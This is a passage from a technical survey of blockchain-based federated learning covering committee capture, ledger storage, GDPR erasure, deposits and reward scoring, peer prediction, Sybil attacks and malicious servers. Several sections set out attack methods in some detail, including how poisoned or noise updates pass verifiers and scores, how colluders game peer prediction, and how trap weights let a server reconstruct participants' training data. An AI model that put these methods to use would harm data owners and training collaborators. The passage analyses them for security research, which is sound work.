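6. The aggregators add the shares and reconstruct only the total. They publish it in a new block with the new model, the commitments and the signatures.
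7. Anyone can multiply the commitments and check the product against the published total.

Step 1 prevents participants from choosing their noise after computing an update. Otherwise, an attacker could pick noise that makes a poisoned update look legitimate to the verifiers. The noise would then disappear in step 5, leaving the poisoned update.

Shayan and colleagues tested the system on MNIST digits with a small classifier of 7,850 parameters. When 30% of the participants labelled their 1s as 7s, Biscotti with 26 verifiers needed no more rounds than ordinary federated learning without an attack. Training also continued when one participant failed and another joined every 15 seconds. But it was slow. With 200 honest participants, 100 rounds took 266.7 minutes, compared with 20.8 minutes for ordinary federated learning, and both reached about 92% accuracy. (The paper puts the ratio at 13.8,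 but these times give 12.8.)

Shayan and colleagues tested the filter under easy conditions. They excluded backdoors and attackers who adapt to Krum, and they divided the data evenly, so honest participants had no unusual updates for the filter to reject. Stronger privacy also weakened the filter. Multi-Krum lost its effectiveness at a privacy budget of 1 or less per round, so they used 2. The published total contains no noise, and from totals of 35 updates they could reconstruct what a typical digit or a typical female face looked like, though not individual training images.

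### Committee capture

Biscotti's filter fails in any round in which attackers hold a majority of the verifiers. If they control a share s of the stake, the probability of this for a committee of k members is at most

p = Σ₍ᵢ﹥ₖ/₂₎ C(k, i) sⁱ (1 − s)ᵏ⁻ⁱ

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of k. With s = 0.3, a committee of three falls to the attackers in up to 21.6% of rounds. Shayan and colleagues saw this happen in a test with three verifiers, where poisoned updates often got through at first. The model recovered because honest participants gained stake over time, from 70% to 87% of the total.

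A committee of 26 brings the probability down to 0.94%, just under the 1% that Shayan and colleagues aimed for. Over 100 rounds, however, this gives a 61% chance of at least one capture, and a single captured round can be enough to plant a backdoor. The risk to privacy is higher, because half of the aggregators, 13 out of 26, hold enough shares to rebuild individual updates. By the same formula, the chance that at least 13 are hostile is about 2.5% per round, or 92% over 100 rounds. These figures are somewhat too high because the formula allows the lottery to pick the same participant twice. Without repeats, and with 60 hostile participants out of 200, the last figure is about 84%.

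Peng, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *VFChain*, also use a committee, but mainly to guard against dishonest aggregation.

1. The blockchain selects a committee.
2. Participants train, sign their models and submit them.
3. The committee combines the models and records a proof of the result on the ledger.
4. An auditor can look up the proof through a special index, without searching the whole chain.
5. A new committee takes over, and the index keeps the handover verifiable.

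The survey *Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) describes step 3 a little differently, with one worker combining the models and a random committee checking the result. According to Boitier and colleagues, VFChain tolerates dishonesty in up to a third of the aggregators, but its experiments had at most ten participants. It also assumes that the participants are honest-but-curious, so a poisoned model would pass with a valid proof.

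Other designs try to choose better committees. In *A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus* (2020), committee members test each update on their own data, and the scores determine who sits on the next committee. This can catch a useless update. But a hostile majority could keep control of later committees by giving its allies the best scores, and an honest clinic with unusual patients might never be elected.

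An attacker can also behave well until it has enough stake or reputation, a problem that Shayan and colleagues left open. *TrustChain* (2025) therefore audits aggregators after they do their work as well as scoring them beforehand. *LiteChain* (2025) re-elects its committee periodically and lets any device dispute the feedback behind a reputation score. A randomly selected organisation then reviews the dispute.

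### Storage and delay

Kim and colleagues simulated BlockFL with updates of 5 kilobits, less than a kilobyte. Boitier and colleagues used an image model whose updates took up 12 megabytes each, although the model, with about 1.7 million parameters, is small by current standards. If 50 participants posted such updates to a ledger every round, each full copy of the ledger would grow by 600 megabytes per round, or 300 gigabytes over 500 rounds.

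Large blocks also cause delay. When two miners solve the puzzle at almost the same time, the chain splits into two versions, called a fork, and BlockFL restarts the round. Kim and colleagues estimate the time until a round has a usable block as

(T + 1/(λM)) · e^(λS)

where T is the time allowed for collecting updates, M the number of miners, λ the rate at which each miner finds blocks, and S the combined time a block takes to reach the other miners. An easier puzzle raises λ, which shortens the wait for a block but makes forks more common. Bigger updates raise S, so the miners have to slow down. The simulated radio links carry about 1 megabit per second. A block with ten updates of 12 megabytes would take some 15 minutes to reach one other miner, compared with a quarter of a second for the blocks in the simulation.

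Later designs keep the models off the ledger. In Fantastyc, several servers share the work of one.

1. The participants selected for the round send their updates to all servers.
2. Each server checks that the sender was selected, saves the update in a separate store under its hash, and signs the hash.
3. Signatures from f + 1 of the 2f + 1 servers form a certificate. If at most f servers are dishonest, at least one signature is from an honest server.
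4. The servers post a batch of certificates to the ledger. The first valid batch settles which updates count.
5. Each server computes the median of those updates, and f + 1 of them must certify the new model.
6. Participants fetch the model from the store and check its hash.

The servers' results differ slightly because of rounding, so each server accepts any model close enough to its own. A dishonest server could exploit this by shifting every parameter by the permitted amount, much as in the small coordinated attacks on the median.

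Only one transaction per round has to reach the ledger. Boitier and colleagues cite a throughput of about 430 transactions per second for Tendermint, the ledger software they used, with a delay of 3.45 seconds on 128 nodes. Sending models between servers takes much longer, so the ledger is not the bottleneck. The table shows the total communication time they calculated for 500 rounds with 50 participants, based on tests with cloud machines on up to three continents.

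| Servers | 6-kilobyte model | 12-megabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 minutes | 3.4 hours |
| 4 | 45 minutes | 5 hours |
| 16 | 197 minutes | 13 hours |

For the larger model, protection against one dishonest server out of four therefore takes about 50% more time. Sixteen servers was the practical limit on these machines. The store still has to hold the 600 megabytes from each round, with enough copies that at least one survives, because a hash can be used to check a file but not to recover it.

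Fantastyc's servers see individual updates. To limit what the servers can learn from them, participants use InstaHide, which blends each training image with several others and flips the signs of random pixels. Mixing four images at a time lowered accuracy from 98.6% to 95.6%, and also replacing averaging with the median lowered it to 92.0%. When 20 of 50 participants sent reversed updates, InstaHide with the median still reached 89.7%, while plain averaging fell to 10%. Boitier and colleagues left backdoor attacks to future work.

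*Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning* (Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues, 2021) uses a private blockchain that only authorised institutions can join. A smart contract enrols new members, and the members elect a leader to merge their models. *Direct prediction of genetic aberrations from pathology images in gastric cancer* describes a version in which the ledger stores only synchronisation information and the members send model weights directly to each other.

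| Design | Who computes the new model | Who checks the updates | What the ledger stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlockFL | every device | miners, by training time | every update, unencrypted |
| Biscotti | a committee of aggregators | a committee of verifiers, with Multi-Krum | totals, models and commitments |
| FLChain | ledger nodes, on encrypted updates | no explicit test for poisoning | encrypted updates and models |
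| VFChain | a committee | no test for poisoning | combined models, signatures and proofs |
| Swarm Learning | an elected member | the group controls who may join | synchronisation data |
| Fantastyc | several servers, which vote | servers, by taking the median | hashes and certificates |

### Signed logs or shared control

A group of hospitals that know one another may not need a blockchain. Each hospital could sign its updates, and one operator could keep a log in which every entry includes the hash of the previous one. If the operator rewrote an entry or showed two hospitals different histories, the hospitals could detect the fraud by comparing their latest hashes and prove it with the operator's signatures. They could then seek a remedy through their contracts or the courts. Rizzini and colleagues' framework accepts any authenticated log, including a blockchain, as the record of training.

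The case for shared control is that an operator can refuse an update, admit a favoured newcomer or shut the project down, and the other members can expose this but not stop it. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* points out that industry competitors may decline to join a federation that concentrates power in one organisation. With a shared ledger, the members can decide together who joins and which updates count.

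Swarm Learning shows that such an arrangement can produce good medical models. Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues used more than 16,400 blood samples and 95,000 chest X-rays to detect diseases including leukaemia, tuberculosis and COVID-19, and the joint models outperformed those trained at single sites. They write that the blockchain gives "robust measures against dishonest participants", but the experiments in the main paper vary the data and the number of sites, not the members' honesty. The protection they describe there is mainly control over who may join and carry out transactions.

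Sharing control of the server leaves its powers in place. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* notes that Swarm Learning still has a central server, but the members elect it and the role moves among them. Each member may therefore get a turn at merging the models and a chance to tamper with the result. In the gastric cancer study, each of the three members sent its weights to the other two, so all of them could examine models that secure aggregation would have hidden. *SwarmMAP*, which labels cell types, also used three members.

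For three hospitals under one contract, a signed log and an independent recalculation of each average would probably work as well as a blockchain. Competitors who cannot agree on who should run the server have a better reason to use one. Both groups still need a separate defence against poisoned updates.

### Permanent records and the right to erasure

Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, people can ask for their personal data to be corrected or erased. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the national data protection authorities, explains how this applies to blockchains in its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), numbered 02/2025. The board adopted the final version on 7 July 2026, replacing a consultation version from April 2025.

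Organisations should generally not store personal data on a blockchain if doing so conflicts with data protection principles. PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026) explains that encrypted and hashed personal data still count as personal data, partly because any encryption may eventually be broken. The EDPB's guidelines recommend keeping the data elsewhere and putting only a proof of its existence on the chain, such as a hash made with a secret key. They also allow commitments that perfectly hide their contents, which become useless once somebody deletes the original data and the secret values needed to open them.

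If an organisation cannot delete an entry, it must be able to make the entry anonymous. If it has not planned for this, it may have to delete the whole chain. During the consultation, some respondents argued that a blockchain's permanence overrides the GDPR, or that decentralised public chains should be exempt. The EDPB (2026) rejected both arguments. It still prefers permissioned chains, where an authority controls access, because they make it easier to establish who is responsible.

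If somebody can recover a patient's scan from an update, the update would probably count as personal data, and BlockFL would keep it in every copy of the chain. Biscotti stores only commitments to individual updates, but each block also contains the total of those updates, from which an attacker can reconstruct a typical member of a class. If all the images in a class show the same person, the reconstruction could be a recognisable face.

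Fantastyc's hashes fit the guidelines better because the updates themselves stay off the chain. However, the published protocol has honest storage nodes keep every file forever, so a hospital would have to add a way to delete them. After an update was deleted, auditors could no longer recalculate the round that used it, and it would still have influenced every later model.

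## Deposits, rewards and the scoring of contributions, from 2019

A ledger can show who sent an update but does not give participants a reason to train honestly, so from 2019 researchers designed payments and penalties to encourage honest training. In an early scheme by Kang and colleagues, participants rated one another and a blockchain stored the ratings. In *An Exploratory Analysis on Users' Contributions in Federated Learning*, Huang, Talbi and colleagues (2020) divided such schemes into a way to score contributions and a rule for turning scores into rewards. When they tested existing scores against malicious participants, they found a trade-off between how well a score revealed the damage and how much computation it took.

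DeepChain's deposits deterred only offences that a smart contract could check. Later designs therefore added audits or scores that test the training itself, but these are sometimes wrong.

### When honesty pays

Suppose honest work costs a participant c and earns a reward R, and every participant locks up a deposit D. A cheat saves c and may also gain g from outside the system, for example from a competitor who wants the model to fail. The system penalises a cheat with probability p and, by mistake, an honest participant with probability q. A penalty takes both the reward and the deposit. The expected payoffs are

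honest: (1 − q)R − qD − c

cheating: (1 − p)R − pD + g

Honesty pays at least as well as cheating if

(p − q)(R + D) ≥ c + g

Suppose c = 4, R = 10 and g = 0, and audits catch 10% of cheats but wrongly penalise 2% of honest participants. Then 0.08 × (10 + D) must be at least 4, so the deposit D must be at least 40. Without false alarms, a deposit of 30 would be enough. *Optimizing Fund Allocation for Game-based Verifiable Computation Outsourcing* (2021) derives the condition without false alarms, p ≥ c/(R + D), for a customer who pays someone to run a calculation and sometimes hires a trusted third party to repeat it.

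Honest participants must also want to join, which requires

(1 − q)R − qD − c ≥ 0

With a deposit of 40, an honest participant in the example expects 9.8 − 0.8 − 4 = 5. Above 290, the risk of being wrongly penalised would make it leave, so the group can choose any deposit between 40 and 290. But if the audits wrongly penalised 8% of honest participants, no deposit would work, because deterrence would require at least 190 and honest participants would leave above 65.

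In general, a suitable deposit exists only if

q/(p − q) ≤ (R − c)/(c + g)

In the example, q can be at most 60% of p. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a network where strangers are paid to run AI models and their earnings serve as collateral. If audits raise too many false alarms per detected cheat, a larger network or a longer period of collecting collateral cannot make up for it.

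If an offence is undetectable, p equals q and the left side of the deterrence condition is zero for every D. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) makes the more general point that raising a penalty cannot change whether a harmful act is more profitable than an honest one if both are equally exposed to it. If a filter flags honest clinics with unusual patients more often than careful attackers, p is below q and a larger deposit favours the attackers.

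In *OPFL*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) calculated deposits for a system that audits a random sample of training steps. Participants commit to their data and gradients before they know which steps the audit will cover. A committee then repeats those steps and accepts small numerical differences. It works on data divided into secret shares, so no member sees the data. In their example, a participant skips 100 of 1,000 rounds and saves one unit of cost. They assume a 1% chance of wrongly penalising an honest participant and add a 10% margin.

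| Share of steps audited | Chance of catching the participant | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.997% | 1.11 |
| 5% | 99.4% | 1.12 |
| 1% | 63.4% | 1.76 |

Cutting the audits to a tenth raises the deposit by only 59%. But a participant that skipped all 1,000 rounds would save ten units, so a deposit of 1.76 would deter it only if the first failed audit also ended its participation.

The false-alarm rate depends on how many training steps the committee uses to set its tolerance. When Su and colleagues used only 20 steps of a language model's training, the audit rejected 32.4% of honest steps on longer texts, but it rejected none when they used 100. The audit would still not detect data that were mislabelled before the participant committed to them.

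### Scoring a contribution

The simplest free-rider sends back the model it received. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025) describes two methods that are harder to detect. A free-rider can add a little noise to that model, or submit the difference between the last two shared models, which resembles a real update. Training usually still succeeds, but the model is worse than it could have been. A flat payment per update would reward all three methods, and a payment based on how much data participants claim to have would reward them for overstating the amount.

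An alternative is to pay each participant for the improvement they bring. The leave-one-out method measures this by comparing the full group's model with the model trained without that participant. Suppose hospitals A and B hold equivalent scans of one disease and C holds scans of another. A model trained on data from A, B or both is worth 60. A model trained on C's data alone is worth 30, and adding C's data to A's, B's or both gives a model worth 90. Leave-one-out would pay C 30 but A and B nothing, because removing either one alone leaves the model just as good.

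The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each participant adds over every order in which the group could have formed.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The three payments add up to 90, the value of the joint model. The method takes a lot of computation because it requires the value of every possible subgroup. Three participants have eight subgroups, counting the empty one, and 30 have more than a billion, so practical systems estimate the result. Somebody also has to supply the test data. If the data include no cases of a rare disease, the clinic that treats it may earn nothing.

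Scoring updates by their loss on a validation set takes less computation, because the server can compute the loss once per update. *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) proposes paying a participant only if this loss stays below a threshold. Its proof that poisoning is unprofitable assumes that the attack significantly raises the loss. A backdoor need not raise the loss significantly, and when it doesn't, the participant who planted it would still collect the reward.

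Cosine similarity needs no test data. It compares the direction of an update a with that of the average update b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. It is quick to compute, but it measures agreement with the group, so it can underpay a participant whose data are valuable because nobody else has them.

All these scores normally require individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. In *Detect & Score*, Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo (2025) scored overlapping groups instead. For example, the server might receive one secure sum from participants 1, 3 and 4, another from 2, 4 and 5, and a third from 1, 4 and 5. If the first and third sums give poor models and the second gives a good one, participant 1 is the likely culprit.

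They tested this with 15 participants and measured detection by the F1 score, which accounts for both missed attackers and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result. With five attackers and evenly divided CIFAR-10 photos, their best method for uneven data, which compares groups within and across rounds, scored 0.98. With unevenly divided photos it scored 0.84, against 0.57 for cosine similarity computed on the individual updates. Repeated tests may weaken privacy, because a participant's model hardly changes between rounds late in training, so a server could combine sums from different groupings to isolate it.

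### Peer prediction

Peer prediction pays participants according to how much they agree with one another beyond what chance would produce. It works without knowing the correct answers, and the arithmetic is simple enough for a smart contract. *Democratizing Federated Learning with Blockchain and Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) outlines a procedure for using it in blockchain-based federated learning.

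1. Participants register on the blockchain, possibly with a deposit.
2. Each trains a model on its own data and uses it to label a public set of images.
3. Each publishes a hash of its labels combined with a secret random number, which fixes the labels without letting others copy them.
4. A random-number service pairs the participants.
5. Both members of a pair reveal their labels and random numbers, and the contract checks them against the hashes.
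6. The contract draws random images for scoring and pays the participants.

Some images are bonus tasks and others are penalty tasks, and participants cannot tell them apart in advance. In the simplest version, a participant receives 1 if its label for a bonus image matches its partner's. To account for agreement by chance, it loses 1 if its label for one penalty image matches its partner's label for a different penalty image.

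Suppose half the images show cats and half show dogs, and an honest participant is right 90% of the time. Two honest participants agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The table shows what a participant earns with different strategies when paired with an honest partner.

| Strategy | Agreement on the same image | Agreement on different images | Expected payment |
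|---|---|---|---|
| Train and report honestly | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Always answer "cat" | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Swap the two labels | 18% | 50% | −0.32 |

Two participants who both swap their labels earn 0.32, as much as two honest ones. If a share m of all participants swap labels, honest participants expect to earn 0.32 × (1 − 2m) and swappers expect the negative of that. Honest participants therefore expect to earn more than swappers only while most participants are honest.

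The design leaves open who combines the models, and Witt and colleagues describe it as a concept that still needs a blockchain-compatible scoring rule. The rule they started from, Correlated Agreement, has to estimate from everybody's reports which labels tend to occur together. In *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) replaced it with the simple matching rule above. They proved that honest reporting earns at least as much as any other strategy if two participants give an image the same label more often than chance, and any given pair of different labels less often than chance. Labels that participants regularly confuse would violate this condition. The proof also assumes that participants care only about their expected payment minus the cost of effort, and that their errors are independent given the true label.

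Without a public test set, the contract can compare the sign of each parameter change instead. This requires each participant's signs to be right more often than wrong. Witt and colleagues tried this on large language models, with participants training small add-on modules (adapters) for general, financial, medical and programming tasks. Free-riders earned about zero, and participants who reversed their signs had strongly negative scores. In a factory test with five participants and 672 photos of circuit boards, the method paid less to a participant with poor data. But multiplying an update by ten leaves every sign unchanged, so the reward would not penalise the scaling used in model replacement.

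Collusion is a more serious problem. Suppose a group agrees in advance on a random list of labels and does no training. Its members always agree on the same image and agree half the time on different ones, so a pair of them earns 0.5 per bonus task, compared with 0.32 for an honest pair. A member paired with an honest participant earns nothing on average. If the pairing is random, members earn more than honest participants once the group exceeds about 39% of the total, even before counting the savings on training. Hashes do not prevent this because the members choose their answers beforehand. The proof does not cover it either, because the group's errors are not independent.

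### FWeb3 and the honest aggregator

In *FWEB3*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a working system that lets people join a paid training task from a web browser. A customer posts the task and its payment rules on a blockchain. Participants pay a fee to join, receive a key to the current model, train on their own data and send encrypted updates to the customer. The customer decrypts and combines the updates, scores each one using estimated Shapley values, leave-one-out or another chosen method, and submits the scores. A smart contract then pays the participants.

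This default mode depends on the customer being honest. The customer could understate scores to save money or favour a friend, and the contract would pay out accordingly. The ledger would show the scores, but participants could not recompute them without one another's updates and the customer's test data, so their only recourse would be to leave. Encryption hides each participant's updates from outsiders and other participants, but the customer sees them all.

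FWeb3 can instead use a committee of aggregators, and the contract accepts the model and scores that a majority of them endorse. This reduces the dependence on one party but takes longer and may require sharing the test data. *AuditFL* (2026) also keeps a single coordinator, but publicly records its actions in each round. *AuditFL* acknowledges that a strategic coordinator may omit updates or choose a weak scoring rule.

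Yan and colleagues tested FWeb3 on 21 rented computers around the world, using a public Ethereum test network. A round took 153 seconds, including 33 for blockchain transactions and 85 for training. The experiments measured speed, cost, accuracy and ease of use, and did not include cheating participants or customers.

### Hidden scores and the noise that passed

Public scores reveal something about each participant's data. In *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning*, Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a reward contract hides the scores. They wrote two Ethereum contracts that both pay in tokens participants can spend on services but not sell.

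The first contract publishes every score and pays in proportion to score times stake. As printed, its formula pays out only part of the reward pool (ten participants with equal stakes would share a tenth of it), but this does not affect their relative shares. In the second contract, participants use a zero-knowledge proof to show that their score is at least 50 out of 100. The contract then pays everyone who passes according to stake alone, because payments on a public ledger are visible and paying in proportion to the score would reveal it.

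Suppose n honest participants have an average score H and an adversary controls K identities that each score S, with equal stakes for all and every score above the threshold. The adversary's share of the rewards is

public scores: KS / (nH + KS)

hidden scores: K / (n + K)

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by S gives K / (nH/S + K). This is smaller than the second fraction exactly when H is greater than S. Hiding the scores therefore helps the adversary whenever honest participants do better work. With 20 honest participants scoring 75 and ten false identities scoring 50, the adversary gets 500/2,000 = 25.0% under public scores and 10/30 = 33.3% under hidden ones. With one false identity, the shares are 3.2% and 4.8%. (The paper prints 25.4% and 3.3% for public scores.)

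In the experiment, 30 participants trained a small network on unevenly divided MNIST digits over 20 rounds, with ten participants selected in each round. Of the five adversaries, two sent zeros, two sent random noise and one resubmitted an old update. Each update's score was 100 times its cosine similarity to the round's average, rounded down, with negative values counted as zero.

Random noise should score close to zero, because in a model with 44,000 parameters it is almost perpendicular to any other update. But the average of K updates contains 1/K of the noise itself. The noise δ therefore has a cosine similarity with the average δ̄ of about

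‖δ‖ / (K‖δ̄‖)

The noise had a length of about 2.1 throughout. In round 2, the average update had a length of 1.73, so the formula gives 2.1/17.3 = 0.12, and the measured value was 0.117. As the model improved, the average update shrank to 0.33 by round 20, for which the formula gives 0.64, and the measured value was 0.640. The noise was enough to pass the threshold of 50 once the average update was shorter than 0.42.

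Scores for honest contributions fell from an average of 72.1 in the first five rounds to 28.0 in the last five, while those for noise rose from 6.1 to 48.8. In one of the three runs, only adversaries passed the threshold in the last four rounds, so they collected all the rewards. In some other rounds nobody passed, and the contract paid nothing.

| Result over three runs | Public scores | Hidden scores |
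|---|---|---|
| Adversaries' average share of rewards | 10.27% | 24.51% |
| Standard deviation of that share | 0.71 points | 6.93 points |
| Inequality among honest participants (Gini index) | 0.22 | 0.46 |

The adversaries made up 16.67% of participants, so the public contract paid them less than their share by headcount and the hidden one paid them more. The hidden contract also replaces proportional payment with a pass mark, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of hiding the scores. A public contract with the same pass mark would have admitted the same noise. The fault in the score affects both designs, and by the last five rounds participants submitting noise would have earned more per head than honest ones even under proportional payment. Comparing each update with the average of the *other* updates would remove the bias, although Sendros and colleagues expect this to complicate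 the proof. They also suggest stopping the training earlier or taking past scores into account.

The experiment relies on an honest coordinator that sees every update and computes the scores correctly. Sendros and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden contract also has a more basic flaw, which is that nothing ties the proof to the score the coordinator assigned. A free-rider could choose a score of 100, prove truthfully that 100 is at least 50, and collect the reward without training. To prevent this, the coordinator could sign each score together with the round and the participant's address, and the proof would have to include that signature. The tests used a stand-in for the proof checker, so the measured losses come from the scoring alone.

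### Sybil attacks and collusion

A participant can also exploit the Shapley value by using false identities. In the example with three hospitals, suppose B registers a second account with the same scans. A's account and B's two accounts now share the 60 equally, so B collects 40 instead of 30, and A's payment falls to 20.

*FedMark-FM* (2026) gives a condition under which such splitting does not pay. If splitting raises the owner's reward by at most s, and the system recognises each of the k − 1 extra identities with probability r and fines it δ, the gain is at most

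s − r(k − 1)δ

B gains 10 from one extra account, so with a 50% chance of detection the fine would have to be at least 20 to offset that gain. Requiring a stake for each identity also helps if payments depend on stake, as in Sendros and colleagues' contracts, because a participant gains nothing by dividing one stake among ten accounts. In their calculation, every false identity had a full stake.

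Attackers can make duplicates hard to recognise. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, trained a model to predict deaths in hospital from 546,028 admissions, split among ten simulated hospitals. One of the defences they tested, FoolsGold, gives less weight to participants whose updates resemble one another. It worked against ten Sybils who trained on mislabelled records. The model's AUC was 0.89 with FoolsGold, but only 0.19 with the median. But when five Sybils added independent noise to a common random update, the honest hospitals' updates resembled one another more than the Sybils' did. FoolsGold shifted its weight to the Sybils, and the AUC fell to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

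Tertulino and colleagues propose admitting only hospitals with a credential from an authority such as a licensing board. A smart contract rejected every Sybil, and the AUC stayed at 0.87 even when Sybils outnumbered hospitals by 15 to ten. But a credential does not guarantee that a hospital is honest. When the two largest hospitals reversed their labels, the AUC fell to 0.41 with plain averaging but stayed at 0.89 with the median. Combining credentials with the median works well for licensed institutions if the authority is honest. Networks that pay anonymous participants in tokens would have to give up open entry to use it.

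Real participants can also collude. *SettleFL* (2026), a protocol for paying rewards on public blockchains, includes a proof that honest behaviour is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by deviating alone. The proof does not rule out joint deviations, such as an aggregator overstating a participant's score in return for half the reward.

### Who pays the checkers

Audits and committees work only if somebody does the checking. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* describes the verifier's dilemma. If nobody cheats and checking takes effort, a checker does best by reporting "success" without looking, but once checkers stop looking, cheating becomes profitable again.

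A bounty for each detected cheat does not fully solve this. If a check costs 1 and the bounty is 100, checking covers its cost only while at least 1% of submissions are false, so checkers earn less as the system deters more cheating. *It Takes Two* (2024) proposes paying checkers through peer prediction, which bases their pay on how their reports compare. It notes that one common family of scoring rules breaks down as the probability of cheating approaches zero, as it would in a successful system. An operator could also plant false updates at a known rate to keep the bounties worthwhile, but participants would then have to trust the operator to keep those updates out of the model.

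In *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025), users of the model pay between $0.001 and $0.01 per round, of which 70% goes to contributors, 20% to the checking committee and 10% to a common treasury. A committee member can lose 30% of its stake for an invalid proof that the updates were added correctly. But the committee is paid only if it accepts the round, so members have a reason to accept a doubtful one when the fault would be hard to prove. Su and colleagues' design includes no pay for its committee, although its deposits deter cheating only if most committee members are honest.

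### The cost of payouts

Ethereum measures computation in gas and charges for each unit. Sendros and colleagues found that paying N participants in one transaction takes 82,253 + 60,738N gas with public scores and 80,300 + 61,509N with hidden ones. Since an upgrade in December 2025, a single transaction may use at most 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) gas, which is enough for 274 payments with public scores or 271 with hidden ones. Larger federations have to split the payments across several transactions or use a rollup, a cheaper network that processes transactions separately and posts compressed records to Ethereum.

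Sendros and colleagues' 20 rounds used a total of 13.0 million gas with public scores. With hidden scores, the projected total is 29.8 million if real zero-knowledge proofs are checked. In FWeb3's worldwide test, one round with 20 participants used 3.5 million gas. Yan and colleagues put the cost at $0.58, using the average price in late February 2026 of 0.084 gwei (billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency) per unit of gas. The same round would cost about $210 at the prices Tertulino and colleagues assumed, which were 20 gwei per unit of gas and a higher ether price.

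Their own system records only a hash from each hospital and pays no rewards, but at those prices a round with ten hospitals would still cost $28 on Ethereum. It would cost about $0.14 on Arbitrum, a rollup. Prices may also change when the network's rules change. In October 2026, they found that a planned Ethereum upgrade, already running on a test network, raised the gas for recording a hash by 33% and nearly tripled the gas for registering a hospital.

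## Servers that alter the model to read participants' data, from 2021

Training on large batches combines many examples into each update, and secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of many updates. Both make it harder for a server to reconstruct data if it only reads what it receives. But updates also depend on the model, which the server chooses. From 2021, researchers showed how a malicious server can set the model's parameters so that examples stay separate within a batch, or participants' updates stay separate within a sum.

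### Trap weights

If only one example in a batch activates a neuron, dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives that example exactly. With ordinary random weights, only luck makes a neuron respond to a single example. Boenisch and colleagues made this far more common by having the server set what they call trap weights for each neuron in a fully connected layer.

1. It picks half of the neuron's inputs at random and gives them random negative weights.
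2. It drops the minus signs, multiplies the same numbers by a factor s slightly below 1, and assigns them in random order to the other half.

If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the negatively weighted inputs usually outweigh the positively weighted ones, and ReLU sets the neuron's output to zero. Suppose a neuron has the weights −1, −1, 0.9 and 0.9 for four pixels. A grey photo with every pixel at 0.5 gives −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, which does not activate the neuron. A photo with pixels 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 gives −0.8 + 1.08 = 0.28, which activates it. Each neuron has negative weights on its own random half of the inputs, so different photos activate different neurons.

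The best value of the factor s depends on the data. For ImageNet photos, 0.99 worked best. At 0.97, hardly any neuron responded and the server recovered about 1% of the photos. At 0.995, nearly every neuron responded, usually to several photos at once, and the server recovered 5.5%. The server can tune s on one batch of similar images, or on images that leak from an ordinary first round.

The table shows the share of one participant's batch of 100 examples that the server recovered without error, using 1,000 neurons. Boenisch and colleagues attacked a fully connected network for MNIST, convolutional networks for the photos and a text classifier for the film reviews.

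| Data | Ordinary random weights | Trap weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 5% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 26% | 54% |
| ImageNet photos | 22% | 46% |
| IMDB film reviews | 25% | 65% |

With 3,000 neurons, the share rose to 75% for MNIST and 58% for ImageNet. Doubling the batch to 200 while keeping 1,000 neurons cut the share to between 25% and 30% on all four datasets.

Several passes of local training did not stop the attack on fully connected networks. When a participant held five batches of ten CIFAR-10 photos, the server recovered 58% of the photos after one pass and 62% after five. The attack was less reliable on convolutional networks, because the server has to set their filters to pass the image through unchanged, and local training soon alters those filters. For ImageNet, the distance between the original and reconstructed images rose from 0.0014 after one pass to 139 after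 two.

Averaging is a much better defence. When Boenisch and colleagues averaged the gradients of 20 MNIST batches, recovery fell from 54% to 2%. Secure aggregation over 20 participants would therefore nearly defeat trap weights, unless the server can also bypass the aggregation.

### Subtraction between neighbouring thresholds

Fowl and colleagues, in *Robbing the Fed* (2021), found a more orderly way to separate the examples in a batch. As Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARES*, the server inserts a fully connected layer at the front of the network and gives all its neurons the same weights. Every neuron then computes the same quantity, such as a photo's average brightness, but each has a different bias, which sets its threshold. A photo activates all the neurons whose thresholds lie below its brightness. If exactly one photo's brightness falls between two neighbouring thresholds,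 that photo activates one of these neurons but not the other, so subtracting their gradients isolates that photo.

Take two photos of two pixels each. P is (0.2, 0.4), with an average brightness of 0.3, and Q is (0.9, 0.5), with 0.7. The thresholds are 0.1 and 0.5. Each photo enters a neuron's gradient multiplied by a factor that depends on the loss, here 0.5 for P and 0.2 for Q. (Dividing by the batch size would change every entry equally, so the example leaves it out.)

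| | Photos that contribute | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron with threshold 0.1 | P and Q | (0.28, 0.30) | 0.7 |
| Neuron with threshold 0.5 | Q | (0.18, 0.10) | 0.2 |
| Difference | P | (0.10, 0.20) | 0.5 |

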